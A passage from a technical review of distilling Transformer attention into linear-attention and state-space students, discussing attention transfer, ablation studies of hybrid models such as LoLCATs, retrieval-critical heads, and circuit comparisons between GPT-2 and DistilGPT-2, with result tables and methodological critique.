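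The student learned to match the teacher's attention but did not become a copy of the teacher. Li and colleagues used CKA to compare the student's internal features with those of the fine-tuned teacher, and found them no more similar than the features of a model trained from scratch. Averaging the predictions of the distilled student and the fine-tuned teacher raised accuracy to 86.3%, which would be unlikely if both made the same mistakes. The student also did worse than the fine-tuned teacher on all four collections of unusual images, by 0.5 to 2.8 points. Two models can process the information they gather quite differently even when their attention is similar and their accuracy is equal. One caveat is that the attention came from the teacher before fine-tuning, which changed the teacher's features considerably.

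Li and colleagues got a better student by copying only the teacher's queries and letting the student learn its own keys. Its accuracy was 85.6%, half a percentage point higher than with exact copies of the teacher's attention matrices. They suggest that the student benefits from being free to adapt its attention to the new task.

Attention Copy did worse than training from scratch with two teachers. It reached 82.5% with a teacher pretrained by a different method, MoCo-v3, compared with 83.0% from scratch. It reached 82.0% with a smaller version of the main teacher, compared with 82.5% from scratch. Attention Distillation still gave small gains with both teachers.

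In *Attention Transfer Is Not Universally Effective for Vision Transformers*, Qin, Yang and colleagues (2026) found clearer failures. They tested 20 teachers from 11 model families, training each student for 20 epochs (passes through the data). Students taught by seven of the families did better than students trained from scratch, and those taught by the other four did worse, with effects ranging from a gain of 13.9 points to a loss of 5.1. The short training makes the gains look large, since a small student without a teacher reached only 63.1%. But the same families still failed when Qin and colleagues extended training to 100 epochs.

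The four failing families have components that the standard student lacks. DINOv2, for example, uses LayerScale, which multiplies the output of each block by learned factors. When Qin and colleagues added the missing components to the student with random initial values, attention transfer helped for all four families. Without a teacher, the components did not help. The student with DINOv2's components scored 60.1%, three points lower than the standard student.

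In the failing students trained by distillation, attention was very close to the teacher's in early layers but diverged sharply in the last three. In the repaired students it stayed close throughout, so low similarity accompanied bad results in these students. The copying experiments are harder to interpret. Qin and colleagues write that copying gives the student the teacher's attention maps by construction. If so, the student that lost 5.1 points had a similarity of exactly 1. But they also describe copying as freezing the teacher's projection weights inside the student, which would reproduce the maps only if the student's layers received the same inputs as the teacher's.

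They also compared starting the student with only the teacher's attention weights and starting it with only the feed-forward weights. With DeiT-Small as the teacher, the attention weights raised accuracy from 66.0% to 71.7%, while the feed-forward weights raised it to 77.7%. With DINOv2-Small, the attention weights lowered accuracy by 1.6 points and the feed-forward weights raised it by 3.9. Much of the success of converted language models may likewise come from the feed-forward networks copied from their teachers.

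Replacing softmax attention with a recurrence is a much larger change than leaving out LayerScale. The results from image Transformers therefore suggest that attention matching is worth trying on state-space students, but they give little reason to expect the same gains.

### Aligning B and C with keys and queries

Wang and colleagues tried it on Vision Mamba with Attention Bridge, the method described earlier. With L student layers, and g(l) as the teacher layer paired with student layer l, the loss is

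L_attn = (1/L) Σ_l ( ‖φ_B(B_l) − K_g(l)‖² + ‖φ_C(C_l) − Q_g(l)‖² )

where φ_B and φ_C are small two-layer networks that translate between the two models. They are necessary because B and C have only 16 entries per token in these students, far fewer than the teacher's keys and queries. Wang and colleagues discard both networks after training, so they don't slow the finished student down. In a test on language models with 1,024 tokens, the loss needed up to ten times less memory than full-matrix matching and ran four times as fast.

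In the image experiments, the student learns to match the teacher's predictions at the same time. These are the accuracies (%) of Vision-Mamba-Tiny with DeiT-Tiny as the teacher, for different fractions of ImageNet:

| Method | 1% | 5% | 10% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only, no teacher | 11.2 | 27.4 | 32.9 | 41.5 |
| Output distillation | 20.4 | 37.0 | 42.0 | 42.7 |
| Starting from the teacher's attention projections | 21.3 | 37.1 | 41.5 | 42.6 |
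| MOHAWK | 21.5 | 36.8 | 45.1 | 44.0 |
| Attention Bridge | 27.8 | 45.4 | 49.2 | 49.4 |

Training ran for 3,000 epochs on 1% of the data and 150 epochs on 20%, so every student saw about the same number of images in total. The columns differ only in how varied those images were. Attention Bridge scored highest in every column. It also scored highest with a larger student and teacher, reaching 54.9% with 10% of the data, compared with 49.4% for output distillation.

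The comparison with MOHAWK does not show that B and C are better targets than the full matrices. Wang and colleagues trained the MOHAWK student to match matrices for only one epoch, but applied the Attention Bridge loss throughout training. They also left out MOHAWK's stage for matching layer outputs, which helped far more than matrix matching in Bick and colleagues' ablation.

A more serious problem is that the aligned student also starts with almost no decay. Wang and colleagues' ablations at 10% of the data suggest that this matters a great deal:

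| Student | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Output distillation only | 42.0 |
| B and C aligned, usual decay | 43.1 |
| B and C aligned, almost no decay | 49.2 |
| Only B aligned | 48.7 |
| Only C aligned | 48.8 |
| B and C aligned with random teacher layers | 48.7 |

With the usual decay, alignment adds only 1.1 points to output distillation. With almost no decay, the total gain is 7.2 points, but Wang and colleagues do not report a student with almost no decay and no alignment. That run would be the most useful addition to the paper, because it would help show whether starting with almost no decay accounts for most of the gain on its own or the two changes work only in combination.

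The last three rows make the first explanation more plausible. A student's mixing matrix depends on both B and C, yet aligning only one of them, or pairing layers at random, lowers the score by at most half a point. If students benefited from learning the right attention pattern at the right depth, wrong pairs should lower it more. Wang and colleagues conclude instead that the bridge itself matters more than careful pairing. This is also possible, because attention can be quite similar across the layers of one Transformer, and a random teacher layer would then still provide some useful guidance.

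When Wang and colleagues replaced the translating networks with linear maps, accuracy fell to 45.0%. With a linear map, the student's B and C must contain the teacher's keys and queries in a simple form. A two-layer network can do some of the translation itself, so the more accurate student was also freer to organize B and C in its own way.

### When matching lasts too long

With all of ImageNet, most of the advantage disappears. Wang and colleagues trained the same student for 300 epochs and switched off alignment at different points:

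| Training | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| DeiT-Tiny, the teacher | 72.20 |
| Output distillation only | 74.56 |
| Alignment for 35 epochs | 74.50 |
| Alignment for 50 epochs | 74.85 |
| Alignment for all 300 epochs | 71.34 |

The student that learned only from the teacher's outputs beat its teacher by more than two points, while the student that kept aligning until the end of training scored below the teacher. Wang and colleagues think that long alignment stops the student from developing representations suited to its own architecture. But alignment sped up early training, which is useful if compute is limited.

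Stopping alignment at epoch 50 gave the highest score, but only by 0.29 points. That gain could be sampling error, since ImageNet's usual test of 50,000 images gives each score a standard error of about 0.2 points, and stopping at epoch 35 gave no gain. Constant alignment lowered the score by more than three points, which is much too large a loss to be sampling error. This loss matters more to somebody using similarity to judge quality, because the student trained longest to match its teacher's keys and queries was the least accurate of the four. However, Wang and colleagues do not report the similarity of its attention matrices.

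In language models, the choice of matching method also mattered less after longer training. Wang and colleagues distilled DistilGPT-2 into a small Phi-Mamba and measured perplexity on C4, a collection of web text. After 2 billion tokens of output distillation, perplexity was 97.3 with Attention Bridge and 105.7 with their version of MOHAWK, a difference of 8%. After 4 billion tokens, it was 50.1 and 51.2, a difference of 2%.

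Wang and colleagues' version of MOHAWK is probably much weaker than the original. Adding the output-matching stage made it worse, raising perplexity on another collection of web text from 58.4 to at least 73.7, whereas the same stage gave Bick and colleagues their largest gain. At the scale of a billion parameters, Wang and colleagues' MOHAWK student averaged 40.4% on five tasks after 3 billion tokens, while Bick and colleagues' student averaged 65.1% on the same tasks after as many tokens. One likely reason is that Wang and colleagues started all students from random weights, whereas Bick and colleagues copied the teacher's feed-forward networks and embeddings. Another may be the learning rate, which for the small models was a hundredth of the one Bick and colleagues chose for output matching.

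### Weights or outputs as the target

Changing only the training target is a cleaner way to judge the value of matching attention weights. Benfeghoul, Delgado and colleagues (2025) did this in *Untangling Component Imbalance in Hybrid Linear Attention Conversion Methods*, using linear-attention students of three language models. They trained only the feature maps, on about 25 million tokens. They trained one version of each student to match the teacher's attention weights, using a cross-entropy loss, and another to match the outputs of the attention layers, using squared error. They then tested both versions without further training.

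On six tasks, the student of Mistral-7B recovered 68.8% of its teacher's average score by matching weights and 69.2% by matching outputs. These percentages sound better than they are, because the tasks are multiple-choice. Mistral-7B still gets 50.4% of its normal score when all its attention outputs are set to zero, which leaves it unable to move any information between tokens. The average accuracies (%) make the comparison clearer:

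| Teacher | No attention | Matching weights | Matching outputs | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 34.4 | 46.9 | 47.2 | 68.3 |
| Mistral-7B, smaller feature map | 34.4 | 43.3 | 42.6 | 68.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 34.2 | 34.6 | 38.2 | 71.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 34.1 | 34.8 | 35.5 | 73.0 |

For Mistral-7B, matching attention weights closed 37% of the gap between no attention and the teacher, and matching outputs closed 38%. With a feature map half the size, matching attention weights was slightly better. Both differences are too small to favour either target.

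For Llama 3 8B, matching attention weights closed only 1% of the gap, while matching outputs closed 11%, possibly because an output loss penalizes errors in the weights only to the extent that they change the output. A loss on the weights also penalizes errors on attention sinks, whose value vectors are often close to zero, and reducing those errors may use much of the student's limited capacity. Benfeghoul and colleagues do not explain the difficulty with the Llama models or report how close the student's weights came to the teacher's. It is therefore unclear whether the Llama 3 student failed to match the weights or matched them well enough for a high cosine and still gained almost nothing.

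The form of the feature map mattered much more than the target. When Benfeghoul and colleagues trained Mistral-7B students to match attention weights, a map based on softmax gave an average of 46.9%, while one based on ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, gave 36.1%. A student evidently needs a layer capable of sharp attention to benefit from either target.

All of these scores come from early in the conversion. A short round of fine-tuning raised the weight-matched Mistral-7B student from 46.9% to 50.7%. Benfeghoul and colleagues do not report the same fine-tuning for the output-matched student, so the gap between the two could grow or shrink in a finished model.

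### Converting without matching

T2R, SUPRA and Liger, three conversion methods listed by Benfeghoul and colleagues, skip attention matching. Each replaces the attention layers and then trains the model to predict ordinary text. The argument for this approach is that attention weights are only a means to good predictions. A linear layer can't reproduce every softmax pattern, so the model may do better with attention weights that suit the layer's limits. Bick and colleagues cite earlier work by Jha and colleagues on distillation between Transformers, which found that combining attention matching with output matching did not help and might hurt.

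Moudgil and colleagues provide the most direct test, although their matching stage compares layer outputs, not attention weights. They build on Hedgehog, a linear-attention method that Zhang, Bhatia and colleagues introduced in 2024. Benfeghoul and colleagues describe Hedgehog as learning an exponential feature map by matching the teacher's attention weights. After their own matching stage, Moudgil and colleagues add Mamba's other components and train the student on ordinary text.

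They divided 10 billion tokens between the two stages in different proportions. For a student of Pythia-1B, whose own perplexity is 13.86, the results were:

| Tokens spent on matching | Student's perplexity |
|---|---|
| None | 15.74 |
| 10% | 14.01 |
| 25% | 14.16 |
| 50% | 14.47 |
| 75% | 15.08 |
| 90% | 15.99 |
| 100% | 25.71 |

The student trained without matching still reached 15.74, so matching is not strictly necessary, but a short matching stage helped considerably. Each increase in matching's share of the tokens beyond 10% made the student worse, and a student that spent 90% of its tokens on matching did worse than one that spent none. The best share may be below 10%, because Moudgil and colleagues tested nothing between 0 and 10%. In Bick and colleagues' final recipe, the two matching stages together took 8% of the tokens.

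Part of the benefit may come from the learning rate. Moudgil and colleagues used a peak rate of 0.01 for the matching stage and about 0.00001 for the second stage. If the student without matching trained its new feature maps at the lower rate, it may have learned them too slowly. Training the feature maps on ordinary text at the higher rate would show whether the student needs the teacher's layers as a target or only needs to learn its feature maps quickly.

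Some of the student's improvement came from components that the teacher doesn't have. With the tokens divided equally between the stages, plain Hedgehog had a perplexity of 14.89. Adding Mamba's decay lowered it to 14.75, the convolution made no difference, and the gate lowered it to 14.47. The gate also added 67 million parameters, so some of its effect may be due to size. Still, the gate would have helped little if the student's layers had to stay as close as possible to the teacher's.

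Perplexity is a poor measure of how faithfully these students copy their teachers, because the second stage trains them on real text rather than on the teacher's predictions. The student of Pythia-160M predicted the training distribution much better than its teacher, with a perplexity of 24.18 against 39.38. But it did worse on LAMBADA, scoring 16.0% to the teacher's 22.4%. LAMBADA depends heavily on attention because it asks for the last word of a passage, which often has to be recalled from earlier in the text.

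## Ablation experiments: which parts of the student do the work

An ablation experiment switches off part of a trained model and measures how much worse the model performs. Such experiments on converted language models have uncovered problems that an average similarity score can hide. Some students contain a linear-attention component that contributes almost nothing to their answers. Others match their teacher on most tasks but lack the few heads that retrieval depends on.

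### The unused linear path

In each layer of the LoLCATs students of Zhang and colleagues, softmax attention covers the 64 most recent tokens ("near") and linear attention covers all earlier ones ("far"). The output for the token at position i is

y_i = [ γ Σ_near exp(q_iᵀk_j / √d) v_j + Σ_far φ(q_i)ᵀφ(k_j) v_j ] / [ γ Σ_near exp(q_iᵀk_j / √d) + Σ_far φ(q_i)ᵀφ(k_j) ]

where d is the number of entries in a key and γ is a learned number that balances the two parts. The shared denominator makes each row add up to 1. The window never grows, so the work per token stays constant. Only the linear part can reach back more than 63 positions in a single step, although information can also travel further by moving a short way in each of several layers.

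Benfeghoul and colleagues tested whether such students use the linear part at all. They converted Mistral-7B and Llama 3 8B with their own version of the LoLCATs recipe, which gives the window and the linear part fixed, equal shares. They then set the output of one or both parts to zero at test time, without any retraining. As a check, they ran the same test on a Llama 3.1 8B student that the LoLCATs team had released, using that team's code. These are the average accuracies (%) on six multiple-choice tasks:

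| Active parts | Mistral-7B | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3.1 8B, released student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher, full attention | 68.26 | 71.32 | 73.01 |
| Window and linear attention | 65.48 | 67.55 | 71.08 |
| Window only | 65.56 | 66.08 | 71.45 |
| Linear attention only | 34.78 | 33.55 | 33.96 |
| No attention | 34.40 | 34.17 | 33.93 |

Two of the three students did slightly better without their linear attention, and linear attention alone worked about as well as no attention. Liger had reported a similar pattern in students that also have a window.

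The linear part contributed somewhat to accuracy. Removing it from the Llama 3 8B student lowered accuracy on HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a passage, from 71.6% to 65.1%. Removing it from the released student lowered accuracy on MMLU's exam questions from 58.9% to 55.6%.

Some of the other tasks are probably too short to test the linear part. In almost all of Benfeghoul and colleagues' students, the WinoGrande score was the same to two decimals with and without linear attention. In students with no fine-tuning, it also equalled the teacher's score exactly. The whole sentence probably fits inside the window, which leaves the linear part no tokens to process.

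Zhang and colleagues had also run ablations, but they trained a separate student for each combination of components instead of switching off the linear part of a finished one. Their Llama 3 8B student averaged 55.3% with linear attention alone and 70.7% with the window added. A student with a window but no attention matching still reached 68.8%, so the window clearly accounted for most of the student's performance.

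But with a different feature map, the student reached only 39.5% without matching, compared with 68.3% with it. The linear part and the window share a denominator, so a badly scaled linear part can leave the window with too little weight. Matching may help partly by preventing this.

Benfeghoul and colleagues trace the problem to the training target. LoLCATs compares the teacher's output with the combined output of the window and the linear attention, so the window can remove most of the error by itself. Mistral-7B trained this way scored 35.4% when they tested it with linear attention alone, compared with about 47% when they trained the linear attention on its own.

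They propose three remedies. The first trains the linear part alone to match the teacher's attention weights and adds the window only at test time. The second, HedgeCATs, starts the same way and then briefly fine-tunes the student with both parts active. The third, scheduled sliding-window dropout, switches the window off at random during fine-tuning. The best version for Mistral-7B switches it off 90% of the time in the first epoch, 75% in the second and 50% after that.

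| Method | Mistral-7B, both parts | Mistral-7B, window only | Llama 3 8B, both parts | Llama 3 8B, window only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoLCATs | 65.48 | 65.56 | 67.55 | 66.08 |
| Window added at test time | 66.02 | 61.66 | 67.91 | 61.83 |
| HedgeCATs, 1 epoch | 65.85 | 65.09 | 68.99 | 66.02 |
| Window dropout, 5 epochs | 66.30 | 64.04 | 68.58 | 64.65 |

All three make the student depend more on its linear part, but they barely improve its accuracy. The best result is 0.8 points above LoLCATs for Mistral-7B and 1.4 points above for Llama 3 8B. The gap between "both parts" and "window only" is wider mostly because the window-only scores are lower.

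Fine-tuning seems to train a student to work with its window alone. With only the window, the Mistral-7B student scored 51.2% on HellaSwag before any fine-tuning, and the LoLCATs version scored 70.6%. HedgeCATs also becomes less balanced with more training. In the Llama 3 8B student, the linear part added 3.0 points after one epoch and 1.7 after five.

For Llama 3.1 8B, the only remedy Benfeghoul and colleagues report reached at most 68.8%, below the released LoLCATs student's 71.1%, so their conclusion that their methods consistently beat LoLCATs does not hold for this model. The comparison is not clean, because the released student had a learned balance between its two parts and different training data.

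### How the combined matrix could still match

A hybrid student's attention matrix could have a high cosine similarity to its teacher's even if the linear part contributes almost nothing. This is an inference, because Benfeghoul and colleagues did not measure cosine similarity.

Suppose the teacher gives two nearby tokens weights of 0.5 and 0.3 and gives a token 500 positions back a weight of 0.2. A student that copies the first two weights and ignores the distant token has a row cosine of

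0.34 / (√0.38 × √0.34) ≈ 0.95

The student may answer a question incorrectly despite the high score if the answer depends on that distant token. If the teacher instead spreads the 0.2 evenly over 400 distant tokens, the cosine is 0.9999, even though the student still gives no weight to tokens that receive a fifth of the teacher's attention.

Inside the window, the student's attention weights start in the same proportions as the teacher's because the student begins with the teacher's queries and keys. The weights outside the window could also match, as they often seemed to in the LoLCATs plots, and still have little effect. They might fall mainly on attention sinks with near-zero value vectors, or later layers might have adapted to do without them.

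A more useful score would be the cosine similarity of only the entries outside the window, which would show whether the linear part had learned anything about distant tokens. In a text of 1,024 tokens, these entries make up 88% of those on or below the diagonal.

### Gather-and-aggregate heads

The heads within a student can differ in importance as much as its components do. MMLU questions list four options and ask for the letter of the right one, so a model has to know the answer and also find its letter in the text. *Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models* (Bick, Xing and Gu, 2025) describes two kinds of heads that models use to do this. A gather head collects the content of each option at the line break that ends the option. In a later layer, an aggregate head at the final position attends mainly to the right option's line break and retrieves that option's letter.

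To test this account, they cut Llama-3.1-8B down to its first 18 layers and removed all but one head from each of the last two of those. The stripped model scored 66% on MMLU. It scored 24% without its gather head and 26% without its aggregate head, both no better than guessing. Its average on tests of general knowledge stayed at 39% in all three cases.

The complete model has other heads that can compensate when one is removed. When it looked up a number in a list of 20 entries, removing the same gather head lowered accuracy from 86% to 76%, and removing the aggregate head lowered it to 62%.

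Bick and colleagues also examined Llamba-8B, a Mamba-2 student distilled from this Llama model with MOHAWK. Its gather and aggregate heads are in the same layers as its teacher's, and their attention patterns are similar but blurrier. But removing the 30 heads most important for retrieval lowered the teacher's MMLU score from 68.1% to 38.7%, and the student's only from 60.7% to 58.1%.

The researchers conclude that the student spreads retrieval over many weaker heads. Results on LAMBADA complicate this conclusion, because the same ablation raised the student's perplexity by 82%, not far below the teacher's 115%. The student evidently relies on those heads for some kinds of recall but hardly at all for MMLU.

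Bick and colleagues also tested the effect of putting heads back. They built another version of the student by training each layer separately to match the teacher's outputs. It scored 64% on general knowledge, close to the teacher's 69%, but only 33% on MMLU, against the teacher's 67%. They then replaced one student layer at a time with the teacher's. Most replacements had no effect or made the student worse, but replacing layer 17 raised MMLU to 50%. Using just one aggregate head from that layer raised it to 44%, and adding a second raised it to 50%, so two of the teacher's 1,024 heads closed half the gap.

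### Keeping 2% of the heads

The same researchers turned this finding into a conversion method in *Retrieval-Aware Distillation for Transformer-SSM Hybrids* (Bick, Xing and Gu, ICML 2026). They keep the heads that matter most for retrieval and replace the rest with state-space heads. To choose which heads to keep, they switch off each of the teacher's heads in turn and measure the drop in accuracy on a synthetic task of looking up values in a list of key-value pairs. The student then goes through the last two stages of MOHAWK but skips matrix matching, so it never trains on the teacher's attention matrices.

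The teachers were Llama-3.2-1B, with 512 heads, and Qwen2.5-1.5B, with 336. The table gives each student's average score as a percentage of its teacher's:

| Attention heads kept | Llama, knowledge | Llama, retrieval | Qwen, knowledge | Qwen, retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 101.4 | 49.2 | 99.1 | 52.1 |
| 5 | 100.1 | 88.3 | 99.2 | 90.4 |
| 10 | 101.3 | 95.0 | 99.0 | 96.4 |
| 20 | 101.9 | 95.8 | 98.9 | 96.9 |
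| All | 103.0 | 98.2 | 100.5 | 99.3 |

Students without attention heads matched their teachers on knowledge tasks but scored only half as high as them on retrieval. Keeping ten heads, 2% of Llama's total, recovered about 95% of retrieval performance.

This figure is somewhat inflated because one of the five retrieval tasks is the lookup task the researchers used to choose the heads. Without that task, keeping ten heads raises the Llama student's average from 66% to 93% of its teacher's. Most of that gain comes from SWDE, a test of extracting facts from web pages, where accuracy rises from 27.7% to 71.1%.

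For comparison, Bick and colleagues kept whole attention layers at regular intervals, as earlier methods do. Students that kept a quarter of the attention layers (128 heads) recovered 89% to 98% of retrieval performance, depending on which layers they kept. Ten well-chosen heads therefore did better than 128 heads in poorly chosen layers. The paper does not include a student with ten randomly chosen heads, which would have been a useful further control.

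An average similarity score would barely register a failure in these heads. If 98% of a student's heads have a cosine of 0.95 and the critical 2% have a cosine of 0.10, the mean is

0.98 × 0.95 + 0.02 × 0.10 = 0.933

If the critical heads had matched as well as the others, the mean would have been 0.95. A different choice of test texts could easily cause a drop of 0.017. One could make the failure visible by weighting each head by how much accuracy the teacher loses without it. If the critical heads accounted for 90% of that loss, the weighted mean would be 0.185.

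Changing the state size suggests that a student can even retrieve better than another while having lower average similarity to the teacher. Bick and colleagues kept 20 attention heads and reduced the state size of the other heads from 64 to 4, which tightly limits the attention matrices those heads can form. The student still recovered 81% of its teacher's retrieval performance, compared with 49% for a student with a state size of 64 and no attention heads. Bick and colleagues did not measure similarity, but the attention matrices of the better student probably matched the teacher's less closely in most heads.

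Some of the converted heads also matter. Bick and colleagues switched off the heads of a finished student one at a time and counted a head as critical if lookup accuracy fell below 70% without it. Of the 20 attention heads, 11 were critical. Only 5 of the 492 state-space heads were, but removing one of those five lowered accuracy to 1.6%.

### Failures on small details

Averaging over positions can hide failures in the same way as averaging over heads. In *HEED*, Liang and Jha (2026) converted Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that answers questions about images, into a hybrid with three Mamba-2 layers for every attention layer. After standard distillation, the student was within 2 points of its teacher on four tests of visual reasoning, but it fell 13.3 points behind on OCRBench v2, which tests reading text in images, and 12.5 behind on InfoVQA, which asks about infographics. In their example, the student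 can still tell that a picture shows a receipt but misreads the digits.

The student's errors were concentrated in a small part of each image. Liang and Jha ranked image patches by how much they differ from their neighbours, which puts letters and chart marks at the top and sky or blank paper at the bottom. The student's internal vectors were 3.6 times as far from the teacher's in the top tenth of patches as in the bottom tenth. Hiding the top tenth from the teacher also changed its answers 3.5 times as much as hiding the bottom tenth. They measured internal vectors rather than attention matrices, but averaging cosine similarity over the rows of an attention matrix also gives a blank patch as much weight as a digit.

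They then gave distinctive patches more weight in the training loss, which raised the OCRBench v2 score from 54.5 with equal weights to 59.2. The teacher scored 63.8. Reasoning scores hardly changed. On the six tests that depend on fine detail, the full method recovered about two thirds of what standard distillation had lost. Further training closed the rest of the gap, although the teacher did not receive that training.

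### Redundancy and unfamiliar inputs

A model may use a component even if removing it doesn't change the model's accuracy. Zeng, Feng and Chen (2026) show this in *Who Asks, Who Answers* with Qwen3.5-9B, a hybrid that was not converted from a Transformer. They gave the model a list of pairs such as "mango=wood" and asked for one of the values. They then removed three linear-attention layers just before the softmax layer where the lookup normally happens. That softmax layer's attention to the right entry fell from 0.83 to 0.06, but accuracy stayed at 100% because later softmax layers made up for the loss.

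Zeng and colleagues got a very different result from a transplant. They took two prompts with the same list but different questions, and copied the output of those three layers at the final position from the first prompt to the second. In 99% of cases, the model then answered the first prompt's question. The linear layers had been determining which entry the model looked up, although it could still look up entries without them.

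The LoLCATs students need the same test. Their linear part may influence the answer when it is present, even if the window can compensate when it is removed. If transplanting the linear part's output from one text to another left the answer unchanged, that would be much stronger evidence that the linear part is unused.

Ablation can also make a component look more important than it is, because later layers receive inputs unlike those in training. When Zeng and colleagues removed the first three linear layers of Qwen3.5-9B, lookup accuracy fell to about zero. But when they replaced those layers' outputs with a simple linear function of each token, accuracy returned to 100%. That function moves no information between tokens, so the lookup did not need these layers to move any. Perplexity on ordinary text, however, rose from 10.6 to 44.7.

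The linear-only scores of the LoLCATs students may be too low for a similar reason, since their linear part was trained together with a window. The window-only scores are better evidence. A less disruptive ablation would replace a component's output with its average over many texts rather than with zero.

Ablation results also depend on the task. When Michalak and Abreu (2025), in *Some Attention is All You Need for Retrieval*, removed the attention layers from RecurrentGemma and Jamba, two families of hybrids, retrieval accuracy fell to zero. *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures* (2026) reports that in two other hybrids, removing the linear or state-space path worsened perplexity more than removing attention did. An ablation can therefore show that a path is unused only on the tasks tested, and none of the six tasks that Benfeghoul and colleagues used requires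 recalling something from thousands of tokens earlier.

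## Circuit experiments: do similar patterns do the same job?

Removing a component shows whether a model needs it, but not what the component does. To find that out, researchers trace circuits, small sets of heads and feed-forward networks that carry out one task together. If student heads that attend to the same tokens as the teacher's also do the same jobs, high attention similarity is good evidence of shared computation. Two teams have examined DistilGPT-2 circuit by circuit, and this is true of some of its heads but not others.

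### Two tasks with known circuits

Even within one model, heads can have similar attention patterns and opposite effects. GPT-2 has such heads in its circuit for indirect object identification, a task Sun and Toneva also used. In this task, the sentence "When Mark and Rebecca went to the garden, Mark gave flowers to" should end with "Rebecca", the name that has appeared only once. The circuit has 26 heads. Some detect that "Mark" occurs twice, others steer later heads away from "Mark", and name-mover heads in layers 9 to 11 attend from the final "to" to "Rebecca" and copy that name into the answer. The circuit also contains negative name movers, which, according to *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025), attend to the earlier names as well but lower the score of the right one.

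The other task, greater-than, uses sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1705 to the year 17", where any ending above 05 is correct. In GPT-2, heads in the first two layers encode the starting year, and heads in layers 9 to 11 compare it with the possible endings.

Researchers test such accounts by activation patching. They pair each prompt with a corrupted version that no longer determines the answer, for example one in which no name repeats. They run the model on both, copy one head's output from the clean run into the corrupted run, and measure how much of the performance returns:

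recovery = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

A recovery near 1 means this head's output is enough to restore the answer. Path patching does the same for a single connection, so only one later component receives the clean activation. The usual measure on the name task is the logit difference, which is the raw score of the right name minus that of the repeated name. A difference of 3 means the model gives the right name about 20 (e³) times the probability of the repeated name.

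### GPT-2 and its half-depth student

Faumi and Sumanathilaka tested both tasks on GPT-2 and on DistilGPT-2, which has half as many layers. With layers paired by relative depth, the two models' heads had a mean cosine of 0.894, as noted earlier. Performance did not follow the similarity:

| | GPT-2 | DistilGPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Name task, accuracy | 94.8% | 35.2% |
| Name task, mean logit difference | 2.94 | −0.47 |
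| Greater-than task, accuracy | 94.0% | 87.3% |
| Greater-than task, probability given to later years | 0.855 | 0.750 |

On the greater-than task, the student keeps 87.7% of the teacher's performance, measured by probability. On the name task, it does worse than chance because it usually prefers the repeated name. Faumi and Sumanathilaka suggest it may favour names it has seen more often, but they did not test this.

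They then looked for student heads that had taken over the name movers' job. To measure the job itself, they computed how much more attention the final token gives to the right name than to the repeated one. These are the best matches they found, where L10H6 means head 6 in layer 10, counting from 0:

| Teacher's name mover | Best student match | Correlation of patterns | Preference for the right name, as % of teacher's |
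|---|---|---|---|
| L9H6 | L0H1 | −0.15 | 0.0 |
| L9H9 | L0H1 | −0.14 | 0.0 |
| L10H0 | L1H6 | 0.44 | −14.6 |
| L10H6 | L1H6 | 0.65 | −21.3 |
| L11H2 | L1H6 | 0.78 | undefined |

L1H6's pattern correlates fairly well with L10H6's, yet its output slightly favours the wrong name. This is better evidence against pattern similarity than the 0.894 average cosine, because Faumi and Sumanathilaka measured the correlations on name-task prompts but the cosines on TinyStories. The heads that matter for names might have much lower cosines on name-task prompts, but nobody has checked.

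The average also leaves out half of GPT-2's layers, because each of the student's 72 heads is paired with only one teacher head. The skipped layers contain 11 or 16 of the 26 heads in the name circuit, depending on which of the paper's two versions of the layer mapping is correct. A student could therefore match every head it is compared with and still lack parts it needs for the circuit's task.

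The collapse is indirect evidence about state-space students, because DistilGPT-2 has ordinary softmax attention and learned from text and the teacher's predictions without attention matching. It may have failed because six layers are too few for a long chain of steps. A converted student usually keeps all its teacher's layers, so it would not have that problem, but its fixed-size state would limit it.

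### How much of the greater-than circuit survived

The greater-than task is more useful for judging shared computation, since both models can do it. Faumi and Sumanathilaka found that the student's L4H1 closely matches the teacher's comparison head, L9H1. The mean correlation between their patterns is 0.945, and the median is 0.981. They conclude that the circuit survived, but they intervened on only part of it:

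| Part of the student's circuit | Evidence |
|---|---|
| L0H1 and L1H5, numbered like the teacher's year-encoding heads | Patched, with recoveries of 0.52 and 0.47 (teacher: 0.61 and 0.56) |
| L4H1, the proposed comparison head | Not patched |
| Feed-forward networks in layers 4 and 5 | Not patched |
| Connections from the early heads to L4H1, and from there to the answer | Not patched |

The evidence for L4H1 is its attention pattern and its direct attribution, which is a calculation, without intervention, of how much a head's output raises the score of the right answers. Faumi and Sumanathilaka left out path patching because the teacher's later heads are in layers that the student lacks. But if L4H1 now does the comparison, the student has a path from L0H1 to L4H1 that one could patch. They acknowledge that testing the full chain would strengthen their claim.

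The overall correlation depends largely on tokens that do not contain the information the task needs. In five example prompts, the teacher's head gives the starting year's last two digits attention weights of 0.10, 0.24, 0.87, 0.09 and 0.08, and the student's head gives them 0.16, 0.18, 0.87, 0.23 and 0.09. Both heads therefore put most of their attention on other tokens in four of the five prompts. The starting years in these examples also end in 02 to 06, so almost any ending is a correct answer.

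### Inherited heads

Faumi and Sumanathilaka attribute L4H1 to active remapping, in which the comparison head moved from layer 9 in the teacher to layer 4 in the student during distillation. Inheritance is a simpler explanation. DistilGPT-2 began as a copy of every other GPT-2 layer, so L4H1 may have been a copy of L9H1 from the start.

Haskins and Adams's matches between heads in the same two models support this. They matched heads by role, and four of their seven pairs have the same head number in both models (teacher head first): L4H4 with L2H4, L4H11 with L2H11, L7H11 with L3H11, and L9H1 with L4H1. With 12 heads per layer, at least four of seven pairs would share a head number by chance about once in 700 times. Student layers 2, 3 and 4 therefore probably started as teacher layers 4, 7 and 9. Two of the other three pairs also fit. Haskins and Adams matched the student's L3H10 to an induction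 head and, loosely, its L5H2 to a name mover. Those two heads would have started as the teacher's L7H10 and L11H2, which are an induction head and a name mover respectively.

If this is right, much of the 0.894 cosine may have existed before distillation began, which a measurement just after copying would reveal.

Inheritance also casts doubt on the results of the search for name movers. The most likely candidates are L4H6, L4H9 and L5H2, which would be inherited from the teacher's name movers in layers 9 and 11, but the search returned L0H1 and L1H6. Faumi and Sumanathilaka considered only the 20 student components with the largest direct effect on the answer. That ranking may be close to random, because the student's strongest layer contributes 0.017, compared with 2.74 in the teacher.

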